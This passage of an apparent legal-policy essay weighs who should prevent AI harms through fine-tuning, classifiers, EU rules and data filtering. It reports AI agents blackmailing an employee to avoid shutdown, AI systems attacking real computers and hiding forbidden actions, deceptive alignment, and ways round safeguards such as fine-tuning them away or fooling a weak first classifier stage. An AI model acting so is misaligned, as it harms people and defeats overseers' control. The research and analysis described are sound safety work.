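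Most of the expense of fine-tuning is in finding good examples and checking that the change hasn't made something else worse, but the total is tiny compared with the cost of pretraining. A developer that knows about a dangerous behavior and could train it away will struggle to argue, under the Hand formula, that the burden was too high. The provider of a hosted model can also give every user the corrected version at once.

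### How far the training carries over

A cheap correction is worth much less if it works only in situations like those in the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues studied whether corrections work in other situations by testing AI agents in fictional dilemmas. In one, the agent reads a company's email and learns that an employee plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The agent can blackmail him to save itself, and models from several companies had sometimes done so.

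The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training had left a gap because nearly all of it consisted of ordinary chats, while the tests required the model to use tools and act on its own. They tried several kinds of extra fine-tuning on Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests covering blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
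| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though the dilemmas in the examples closely resembled those in the tests. Choosing the examples by their preference-model scores worked even worse. The researchers think those scores were a poor measure of behaviour in these situations.

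Training on the advice conversations was much more efficient, although they looked nothing like the tests. In each one, a person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant helped them think it through. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's written principles more closely.

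Training on advice also gave the best overall result in a broader behavioural audit. Training on dilemmas similar to those in the tests raised the test scores without a matching improvement in the audit. A developer that trains on its own test can therefore get an excellent score while the model remains nearly as unsafe as before, and it loses its best way of detecting the problem. A court that wants evidence of reasonable care should ask for results from tests that were not used in training.

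The researchers also trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and on stories about AIs that behave well, which cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a further experiment, the benefits of such documents survived later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand. Someone who inspects only the fine-tuning examples could therefore miss the difference in values.

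Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another Anthropic team seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. He says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that, outside fictional tests, Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

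The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues showed that well-chosen training can carry over to some unfamiliar situations, but they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and acknowledge that their tests could miss dangerous cases. Tests may be especially likely to miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing different aims. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that training on human feedback isn't robust to it.

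So a developer can't assume that its safety training will hold in a product it has never tested. If the pharmacy lets its chatbot place orders and change prescriptions, the pharmacy knows this and the developer may not. The pharmacy is then better able to test the chatbot with those powers, or to take them away.

### When somebody else fine-tunes the model

A deployer can also change the model. Suppose the pharmacy pays to fine-tune a hosted model on 5,000 of its customer service conversations so that the chatbot sounds like its staff. The conversations are harmless, but customers in them nearly always get what they ask for, so the model becomes less likely to refuse requests of any kind. A few weeks later, it answers a distressed teenager's question about overdoses that it would have declined before the fine-tuning.

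The pharmacy could have retested the model before using it, but its staff may not know that fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals, and they would need a good set of dangerous questions to check. The company that sells the fine-tuning service can build that set once and run it on every customer's model.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 customers each spend $20,000 on their own safety tests, for a total of $20 million. If the service instead spent $200,000 on a shared set of tests and $50 to run them on each model, the total would be $250,000. The service can also mix refusal examples into each customer's training data and decline to host a model that fails. It is usually the least cost avoider for accidental damage to general safeguards. Some customers, especially hospitals, will object to the service reading their training data, but it can test the finished model without doing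 so.

The least cost avoider changes when the harm comes from the customer's particular purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, describe a modified model that gives harmful advice to a suicidal user because its specialised training left out important psychological warning signs. A general test might not detect this omission. The customer who modified the model chose the training material and knew whom the product was for, so they could have prevented the harm at lower cost than the fine-tuning service or the original developer.

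A customer who removes safeguards on purpose may, like the fraudster, be out of the law's reach, but the fine-tuning service can still catch him by testing the fine-tuned model. Once a model's weights are openly released, there may be no such service, so the original developer has to act beforehand, by choosing safeguards that are harder to remove or by keeping the weights closed. The developer can also publish its safety tests with the weights, so that honest modifiers can easily check whether they have accidentally damaged the safeguards.

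Hacker and Holweg suggest that investigators trace responsibility for a harmful answer by giving the same request to a saved copy of the original model, if one exists. If that copy doesn't produce the harmful answer under standard test conditions, investigators would reasonably attribute the fault to the later changes. Hacker and Holweg make a narrow exception for cases such as a developer's failure to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

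This test is useful for showing what changed, but it can point to the wrong party. In the pharmacy's case, the original model would refuse the teenager's question, so the pharmacy would appear to be at fault, although the service could have caught the problem for $50. A developer whose model stops refusing after a trivial amount of training would pass the test every time. Investigators should also ask who could have foreseen the change and tested for it.

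### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, separate from the product liability rules on substantial modification. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document the model. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

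The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't settle who has these duties after somebody fine-tunes a model. The European Commission (2025) tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat a modifier as the provider only if it changes the model significantly. The Commission takes it as an indication of significant change if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original model.

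If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of a fixed threshold. The threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 for other models. A modifier who becomes a provider generally must document only the changes and the new data. If the original model posed systemic risk, though, the modifier must also meet the additional safety duties and notify the Commission.

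A third of the training for gpt-oss-120b would come to about 700,000 hours on an H100 chip, or $2.8 million at $4 an hour. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach this level, and its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a way to let most companies build on existing models without heavy regulation.

The Commission's reasoning partly follows the least cost avoider test. The Commission argues that the modifier should assess how such a large modification will change the model's systemic risk, because the original provider can't reasonably foresee it. The threshold is relative because training on the same data takes more computing for a larger model, so under a fixed threshold, identical changes could have different legal consequences depending on the model's size.

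But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of control over the risk. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, and restoring some of the filtered knowledge took 305 million. Since the model's size stays the same, the restoration used about 1/1,800 of the original computing, or about 1/600 of the Commission's threshold. At the same rate per step, undoing an ordinary safeguard in 300 steps would take about 1/60,000 of the original computing. But a university that used half the original computing to teach a model African languages would cross the threshold even if every safeguard still worked.

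Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) treat fine-tuning as one of several loopholes in laws that rely on the amount of computation used in training. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one. Still, a company can usually measure this computation before training starts, whereas a change in behaviour may be difficult to measure even afterwards.

The Commission's one-third threshold is only indicative, and what matters is whether the change was significant, including for systemic risk. Someone who removed a powerful model's safeguards with very little training might therefore still count as a provider, although the *General FAQ* describes the rule as if crossing the threshold were necessary. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission also expects it may change its approach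 as the technology develops.

The Act's rules for complete AI systems depend more on how the system is used. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), someone who modifies a system so that it becomes high-risk may become its new provider. A company could do this by adapting a general chatbot to screen job applicants, even if the change took very little computing power.

Hacker and Holweg would keep a computing threshold for general-purpose models but also ask whether a modification introduces a new risk or makes an existing one worse. The added question would cover the removal of safeguards even when it takes little computing power. It would also give small companies more to assess, so Hacker and Holweg propose simpler compliance options for these companies but would still hold them liable.

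For hosted models, a footnote in the Commission's guidelines may be more useful than the threshold. When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API, it isn't obvious whether the customer or the original provider has modified it. The Commission would decide case by case, and says control over the weights may be an important factor. In the pharmacy's case, the company hosting the model controls the weights and can also run the $50 test.

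## Classifiers that screen inputs and outputs

Users can sometimes talk a fine-tuned model into an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. A classifier gives the company running the model another chance to stop that answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the difference on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using jailbreaks about chemical weapons that worked on a model with no refusal training. Claude's own training stopped 14% of them, and adding classifiers raised that to 95%.

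### From written rules to a detector

Anthropic starts with what it calls a constitution, a list in plain English of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. A classifier trained without the permitted categories blocks too many harmless questions.

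A language model with no refusal training then writes questions and answers in every category. The researchers create more examples by translating these, rewording them and inserting them into known jailbreak prompts, and they have a model invent further attacks. They also add many harmless conversations. Finally, they fine-tune a language model, usually a smaller one than the model it will guard, to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

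The developer can generate training data from rules instead of waiting for real criminals to supply examples. If a new danger appears, the developer can add a rule and generate more data. But the classifier will probably miss a harm that nobody thought to put in the rules.

### Stopping an answer halfway

Anthropic's first system had two classifiers. One read the user's message before the model replied, and the other read the reply. Chatbots show an answer as the model writes it, so a classifier that waited for the last word would either delay everything or act too late. The output classifier instead makes a new estimate after every token. If p(t) is its estimate, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful, the system stops the answer as soon as

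p(t) > threshold

An answer about a toxin might begin with how the toxin affects cells and score 0.02 for several sentences. If the answer then turns to how to make the toxin, the score might jump to 0.7, and the user would be left with only the paragraph of textbook biology.

The software around the classifier also has to work. During testing, the classifier caught the harmful answers one participant got from the model, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through each time, so the participant seemed to have beaten the whole system. In product liability terms, this looks more like a manufacturing defect than a design defect, because the system departed from its own specification.

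### Choosing the threshold

A lower threshold misses fewer harmful answers and blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a harmful answer would cause damage H, and wrongly blocking a harmless one costs c. If the classifier's estimate p is accurate, blocking is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × c, so the best threshold is

c / (H + c)

If wrongly blocking an answer costs $1 and a harmful answer about picking locks would cause $99 of damage on average, the system should block any answer with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If the subject is an engineered virus and the damage would be $100 million, the threshold drops to about one in 100 million, and the system would block almost every question about viruses. No classifier estimates probabilities that small accurately, so in practice the company has to decide which whole subjects to block.

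Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds differently. They first capped false alarms, allowing, for example, an increase of at most half a percentage point on one collection of everyday conversations, and then chose the settings that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. This keeps customers happy but sets no limit on the number of missed harms. A court applying the Hand formula would want to know why the company chose those limits and how much harm the misses were likely to cause.

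### The first version

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 were active. They offered up to $15,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that works on most dangerous questions in a subject. In over 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for any company to sell it.

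The researchers then built a more practical version with better training data, new thresholds and smaller classifiers. Compared with using no classifiers, it raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals amounts to only 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, so the true figure could easily have been 0.2 or 0.6 percentage points. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

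The 3,000 hours of testing and the 0.38% figure come from different systems. The practical version did well against a large set of automated attacks, which is weaker evidence than withstanding people paid to break it. Anthropic later acknowledged that a participant in one of its bounty programmes had found a universal jailbreak of the first generation.

### A cheap probe in front of a stronger classifier

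The first version judged questions and answers separately, but an answer can look innocent when read without its question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that reads the question and answer together. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in it less than half as often, but it cost 50% more to run.

To save money, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of it. The cheap one reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious, so the average cost is

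cost of first stage + (share passed on × cost of second stage)

Their first stage cost about a third as much to run as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. Together, the two stages therefore cost about 43% (0.33 + 0.10) of what it would have cost to run the second stage on all traffic. A false alarm at the first stage only sends the exchange to the second for a closer look, so the first classifier can be set to flag exchanges on weaker evidence.

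The final design replaces the lightweight classifier with a probe. As a model writes, it computes activations, the internal numbers that circuit breaking alters. The probe multiplies each of these numbers by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only this arithmetic, which takes very little computation. The system also averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one odd word could stop a harmless answer.

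The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a stronger classifier, and the final score weights the probe slightly more than the classifier. The combination works better than either one alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They counted a vulnerability as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

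| Design | Computing cost, first version = 100 | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

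The table counts only the compute used by the safeguards, not by the model they guard, so the 3.5 means that the final design uses 3.5% as much compute as the first version's classifiers. The 23.7% in the earlier paper was measured against the compute used to run the model. Taking 3.5% of 23.7% gives about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's estimate that the new design would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4. The researchers also report a 40-fold reduction, but that compares the final design with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four.

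Anthropic compares the newer version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the original's 0.38%, but when the researchers rebuilt the first version with newer settings, its rate was only 0.073%. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from those settings or from different traffic. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", which normally means recording what a system would have blocked without blocking it.

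The evidence that the final design is cheaper is much stronger than the evidence that it is safer. Testers attacked it for over 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which is encouraging, but they found only one serious vulnerability, which is too few to give a reliable rate. If the final design were no safer than the two classifiers in sequence, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one such vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. If it were only as safe as the first version, the chance would have been about 12%. These figures treat each attempt as independent, which favors the final design, since one tester may try the same idea a thousand times.

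Participants in the bounty programme also missed some weaknesses. None of them found a universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers past the two classifiers in sequence, but expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already warned in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that two-stage designs could be vulnerable, because an attacker who fools the weak first stage never faces the strong second one.

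A successful jailbreak may still give the attacker a worse assistant. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a difficult science test, but its score fell to 49% under one jailbreak method and 32% under another. An amateur who can't recognise a wrong answer would be taking quite a risk by following one. But the drop varied between methods, so somebody may find one that does less damage to the model's abilities.

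### How many people get blocked by mistake

Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and nearly everything it refuses is harmless. It would wrongly block about 380,000 answers a day at a refusal rate of 0.38%, and about 50,000 at 0.05%.

Both figures are upper bounds, because some of the blocked exchanges are dangerous. If one exchange in 10,000 is dangerous, the service receives 10,000 of them a day. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the classifier blocks 50,000 exchanges a day. If it catches 95% of the dangerous ones, 9,500 of those blocks are correct and 40,500 are mistakes. For weapons of mass destruction, the share of dangerous exchanges is probably far lower, so the number of mistakes would be closer to 50,000.

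The mistakes also affect some users more than others. Someone planning a holiday may never see one, while a toxicologist may run into them every day. An average over all traffic doesn't show this difference, just as a general knowledge test doesn't show how much less useful a data filter has made the model for virologists.

### Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers, which covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to train rival models on Fable's answers. Anthropic sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told users about the switch. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, but it clearly reflects far more blocking.

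When a flagged request goes to a weaker model instead of being blocked, a false alarm does less harm because the user still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. This lowers c in the formula for the threshold, so the company can justify a lower threshold, as long as the weaker model can't do the same damage.

Anthropic calls the harmless requests that it blocks on purpose a "safety margin". Someone who gets slightly past the classifier is likely to reach only harmless material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes such a case. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When the US government learned of this, it put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it shut both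 models off for everyone on 12 June.

By 30 June Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, it says, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, and the government had lifted the controls. This took eighteen days, far less time than pretraining a model again. But the new classifier also blocked more harmless programming work, and Anthropic had found in tests that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so by the company's own account the change prevented little harm. Its main benefit may have been to get the models back into use.

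Correcting the opposite mistake, blocking harmless requests, took longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules, consulting experts and retraining the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help people with lab results and homework, but it still wouldn't help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional biologists without special access.

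Customers had given Anthropic a reason to make the change. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests among models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. A fraud victim can't apply similar pressure by switching to another model, so market pressure mostly pushes thresholds upwards.

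Anthropic widened the safety margin in cybersecurity for the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model was more capable, and still reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 produced at launch.

Two public institutes have tested these safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong, while the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief early test. The second finding is more informative, because skilled testers got further in a short time than a public bounty programme did in over 1,000 hours. Both findings come from Anthropic's summaries, so a court or a customer would want the institutes' own reports.

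### Training the model to suit its filter

Developers usually fine-tune a model first and add the classifier afterwards. Ball and Haupt (2025) argue in *Don't Walk the Line* that this order can cause problems, because fine-tuning that only makes a model less likely to be blocked can leave many answers just below the blocking threshold, where the classifier makes most of its mistakes.

To put their argument in numbers, let t be the probability that an answer is harmful, and suppose the filter blocks any answer for which t is 0.5 or above. A displayed answer is worth 1 to the user, minus t for the expected harm. A blocked answer is worth −(1 − t), because it had a 1 − t chance of being harmless.

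| Probability of harm | What the filter does | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | Shows the answer | 0.95 |
| 0.45 | Shows the answer | 0.55 |
| 0.55 | Blocks the answer | −0.45 |
| 0.95 | Blocks the answer | −0.05 |

Blocking doubtful answers often deprives people of good ones, which rarely happens when the blocked answers are almost certainly harmful. Ball and Haupt therefore rewarded models for writing helpful answers that a filter could confidently classify as safe or unsafe. They tested this on four models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, using another AI model to grade the answers that passed the filter. Harmfulness fell in all four. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.19 to 0.04, and helpfulness stayed about the same. When they left helpfulness out of the reward, the smallest model learned to refuse nearly everything.

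The method rewards a flagrantly harmful answer about as well as a clearly safe one, because the filter will catch the harmful one. A model trained this way could be more dangerous than an ordinary one if the filter failed or somebody removed it, so a developer should be wary of releasing its weights. The experiments used only fairly small models and test questions much like the training questions, and they didn't include attackers who had studied the filter.

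### Who can run a classifier, and what it costs

If a company spends $1 million a day on running a model, a safeguard that adds 23.7% costs about $87 million a year, and one that adds 1% costs $3.65 million. Filtering the data for a leading model might also cost a few million dollars, but the classifier's cost recurs every year. A developer could have argued that the older figure of 23.7% was too heavy a burden for anything short of a catastrophic risk, but that argument is hard to make at 1% for any serious harm the classifier can reliably detect. At that price, false alarms become the main burden.

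Only whoever runs the model can use the cheapest design, because the probe needs the model's activations. A pharmacy that rents a model through an API receives only text, but it can still run its own classifier on that text, for example to check children's doses. The host is probably the least cost avoider for harms that look the same in every product, such as weapons or hacking, because it can screen all its customers' traffic for less than they would pay to do it separately.

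The advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights, since people who download the model can run it without the classifier and the probe. So a developer that relies on a classifier for its hosted model can't count on that protection when deciding whether to release the weights.

### Reading and keeping private conversations

Classifiers work well because they examine the actual exchange, but this also intrudes on privacy. An automatic check that stores nothing is a fairly small intrusion. But a company has to keep records to catch some misuse, because it doesn't show up in any single exchange, as when someone spreads a project over fifty innocent-looking questions.

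When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic to be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who had previously been able to avoid retention. It promised not to train models on the data and to log each time an employee viewed it. Businesses objected that they couldn't use the model with sensitive information. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement for these customers and promising a new system that would eventually give them the privacy of zero data retention. In November, Anthropic still listed its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as needing safeguards that rely on usage stored over a period of time.

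The cost of storing exchanges includes the risk of losing a hospital's business or exposing its patients' records in a break-in. If a large customer insists that the host store nothing, the host can still block single exchanges but can no longer look for patterns across them. The customer can look for those patterns in its own logs, and it knows which of its staff have a reason to ask about toxins, so it may then be the least cost avoider for misuse by its own employees.

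### Does detecting danger create a duty to act?

A classifier also creates evidence that the provider knew about a danger. The Raines use such evidence against OpenAI, alleging that its software flagged hundreds of their son's messages and that nothing stopped the conversations.

American courts don't usually require people to protect strangers from somebody else's wrongdoing. But in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot provider knows its users much less well than a therapist knows a patient, and most of its alarms are false. However, it may be the only party that has seen the threat, and it can act within seconds.

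The Hand formula suggests that a provider's duty to act on a flag depends on how burdensome the action is. In the earlier example, an exchange has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous before the classifier is applied. Of the 50,000 exchanges flagged each day, 9,500 are dangerous, so a flag raises the probability to 19%. That is ample reason to block an answer about weapons, because blocking it is a very small burden. It may also justify having a person review the conversation. At $5 a review, checking all 50,000 would cost $250,000 a day, so the provider might start with the most serious subjects and with accounts that are flagged repeatedly.

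If the provider reported every flag to the police, it would make 40,500 mistaken reports a day, many of them about novelists, nurses and students. Only evidence that makes harm much more probable, such as a reviewer's conclusion that a user has named a victim and a date, would justify a report. When a user is suicidal, even stopping the answer could do harm if nothing replaces it, so a reasonable response might be to change the conversation and offer a way to reach a person.

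If liability depended only on what a provider actually knew, providers would have an incentive to switch off their classifiers, or delete the alarms unread, and then plead ignorance. Courts can remove that incentive by asking what the provider should have known, as the court did for therapists in *Tarasoff*. A provider that could have screened its traffic for 1% of its computing bill, and chose not to, would then be in no better position than one that screened it and ignored the result.

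## Harms that can be recognised without context and harms that cannot

A classifier sometimes cannot tell from the full text of an exchange whether the answer will do harm. For example, an IT department and a thief could both ask for the same email telling staff to reset their passwords by Friday. A sexual picture of a child, by contrast, is harmful whoever asks for it.

Curl and Rozenshtein call a harm context-independent if people can identify it without knowing much about how someone is using the AI, and context-dependent if they can't.

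### What the output alone can reveal

Suppose that a share p of the people who request a particular output will do harm with it. A detector that examines only the output has to treat them all alike. If it blocks the output, it is wrong about a share 1 − p of them. If it lets the output through, it is wrong about a share p. Even a flawless detector therefore makes mistakes in at least this share of cases:

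min(p, 1 − p)

A sexual picture of a child is harmful with a probability of essentially 1, so the lowest error rate a detector can achieve from the picture alone is essentially zero. If one in 200 requests for the password email comes from a thief, the lowest error rate is 0.5%, which the detector achieves by blocking nothing and therefore catching no thieves. Analysing the text better won't help, because the detector would need information about who is sending the email or where its link leads.

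A harm that can be recognised without context may still be hard to detect, because software may have to judge from a picture whether somebody is 17 or 19. Other material, such as nudity, is easy to recognise but usually harmless. Early measures, such as filtering training data, work best on material that is both easy to recognise and harmful in nearly every use.

This is the reasoning behind Curl and Rozenshtein's rule of thumb that upstream measures are blunter. They apply it to the whole industry, counting chip makers, cloud companies and data suppliers as upstream, and developers, deployers and platforms as downstream. The rule also applies within a single company, because a developer filters training data before the model has any users.

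### The argument for acting early

The argument for preventing harm before release has three premises:

1. Some outputs are harmful in any setting.
2. A few developers can act once for everybody who uses their models.
3. A measure built into the weights stays with the model after release.

If all three are true, a developer can prevent these harms more cheaply than thousands of deployers acting separately.

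Very few outputs are harmful in every setting, as Curl and Rozenshtein concede. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that safety nearly always depends on context. They allow a few exceptions, including AI-made child abuse images and copyrighted text that a model has memorised. The copyright example is doubtful, since a licence can make the same passage lawful. But one grave harm is enough for the argument, and nobody has a legitimate need for a public image generator that makes child abuse images.

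The claim about a few developers is weaker, because someone who wants a harmful output can choose the least careful developer. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that when a market is easy to enter, rules that bind only established companies may move the activity to less scrupulous ones. But small developers mostly build on other people's models and datasets, so cleaning those protects many products at once. This argument is stronger for leading language models, which few companies can afford to train, than for image generators, which a research group can train on eight chips.

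People can undo a data filter with little effort, but it still stays with the model better than an output classifier, which they can simply leave off. To be the better choice on this criterion, a measure in the weights only has to last longer than the alternatives.

### The argument for acting late

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Most harm depends on how people use an output.
2. Deployers can see how people use it.
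3. Deployers therefore make fewer errors than developers acting before release.

Narayanan and Kapoor support the claim about use with the example of phishing, in which a thief sends an email that leads people to a malicious web page or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the model has no access to the page. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, its developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all. Similarly, a model can summarise a news story accurately, and somebody can then spread disinformation by posting the summary in a misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

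Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this in a footnote about intimate images made without the subject's consent. A model can't determine whether the person consented, so it can avoid making these images only by refusing to make any intimate images. They think this trade is worthwhile for many developers, but that refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify. Where to prevent a harm therefore depends on how damaging false positives would be, as well as on whether recognising the harm requires context.

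Deployers often see only part of the use. A thief can copy a phishing email out of a chatbot and send it from another service, and no one monitors an open-weight model that he runs on his laptop. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that whoever hosts a model can review hundreds of requests from one account and treat a real attack as evidence of what the account was for. They would also put defences where the attack arrives, such as an email scanner that can check a link the model never processed.

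Good information prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that measures close to the user put the work on companies that may lack the money or motive to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor would require anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, and they cite the least cost avoider principle in support. That would deal with reluctant hosts, but not with delay. Closing an account after a spam campaign still prevents the next campaign, but closing one after somebody has released a virus is too late. For irreversible harm, a blunt early measure may be cheaper overall despite its errors.

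Late measures can also burden people who have no connection with AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that everybody now has to wonder whether a realistic photograph is genuine. In Calabresi's terms, that effort is part of the cost of preventing accidents, even though no company bears it.

### Abuse images in a public dataset

Child abuse images are the clearest case for acting early, but the people who assembled LAION-5B, one of the most widely used image datasets, failed to keep them out. The dataset is a public index of billions of online images and their captions, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected abuse images in it. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* (2023), outside experts had confirmed 1,008 of them.

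The researchers mainly used tools such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which computes a fingerprint of each picture and compares it with those of known abuse images, so nobody has to look at the pictures. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* recommends that anyone collecting a new dataset run the same check or partner with a child safety organisation.

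LAION, the nonprofit that built the index, said it used "rigorous filters" to remove illegal content, and Fortune (2023) could not establish how the images had passed them. David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, thought the builders were enthusiasts without much experience of safety measures. Fingerprint matching would probably have caught most of these images, since the researchers found them mainly that way. It would have been a small burden compared with a very serious harm, which is the easiest kind of case under the Hand formula.

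LAION withdrew the dataset and, as 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports, republished it after removing thousands of links. Removing the links couldn't fix copies that other people already held or models they had already trained. One check by LAION before publication would have protected every developer who used the dataset, though developers could also have run the check. A data supplier usually has little control over AI harm, but here LAION may have been the least cost avoider.

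Fingerprints match only known abuse images, and a model can produce new ones without having trained on abuse images. Fortune (2023) reports that, before the LAION discovery, researchers thought image generators did this by combining what they learned from adult pornography and ordinary photos of children. A case study from the child safety organisation Thorn, published by Partnership on AI (2024), describes one early open-weight generator as uniquely risky, partly because its training data contained both kinds of material as well as abuse images. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by keeping adult sexual content and pictures of children out of the same training set.

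Removing images of children from the training data seems to work poorly. Cretu and colleagues (2025) tested this with a harmless substitute, pictures of a child wearing glasses. Existing detectors couldn't find every image of a child in a dataset, and the protection was weak even when only a small percentage remained. A generator trained without images of children would also be useless for illustrating schoolbooks. Most products would lose much less if the developer removed adult sexual content instead.

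### *No Safe Dose*

The evidence is better on how filtering affects image generators in general. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on collections of up to about 8 million pictures that differed in how many were unsafe. An AI detector labelled the pictures using nine categories, including nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm. Each trained model then produced 1,000 pictures from ordinary prompts and 9,000 from adversarial prompts, which are meant to draw out unsafe content.

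| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (filtered) | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (original collection) | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

On adversarial prompts, the model trained on filtered data produced unsafe pictures 18.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the model trained on the original collection, a reduction of about a fifth. The reduction was about a third when compared with another model, which produced unsafe pictures 28.2% of the time, but the researchers had raised the unsafe share of that model's training data to 5% by duplicating unsafe pictures.

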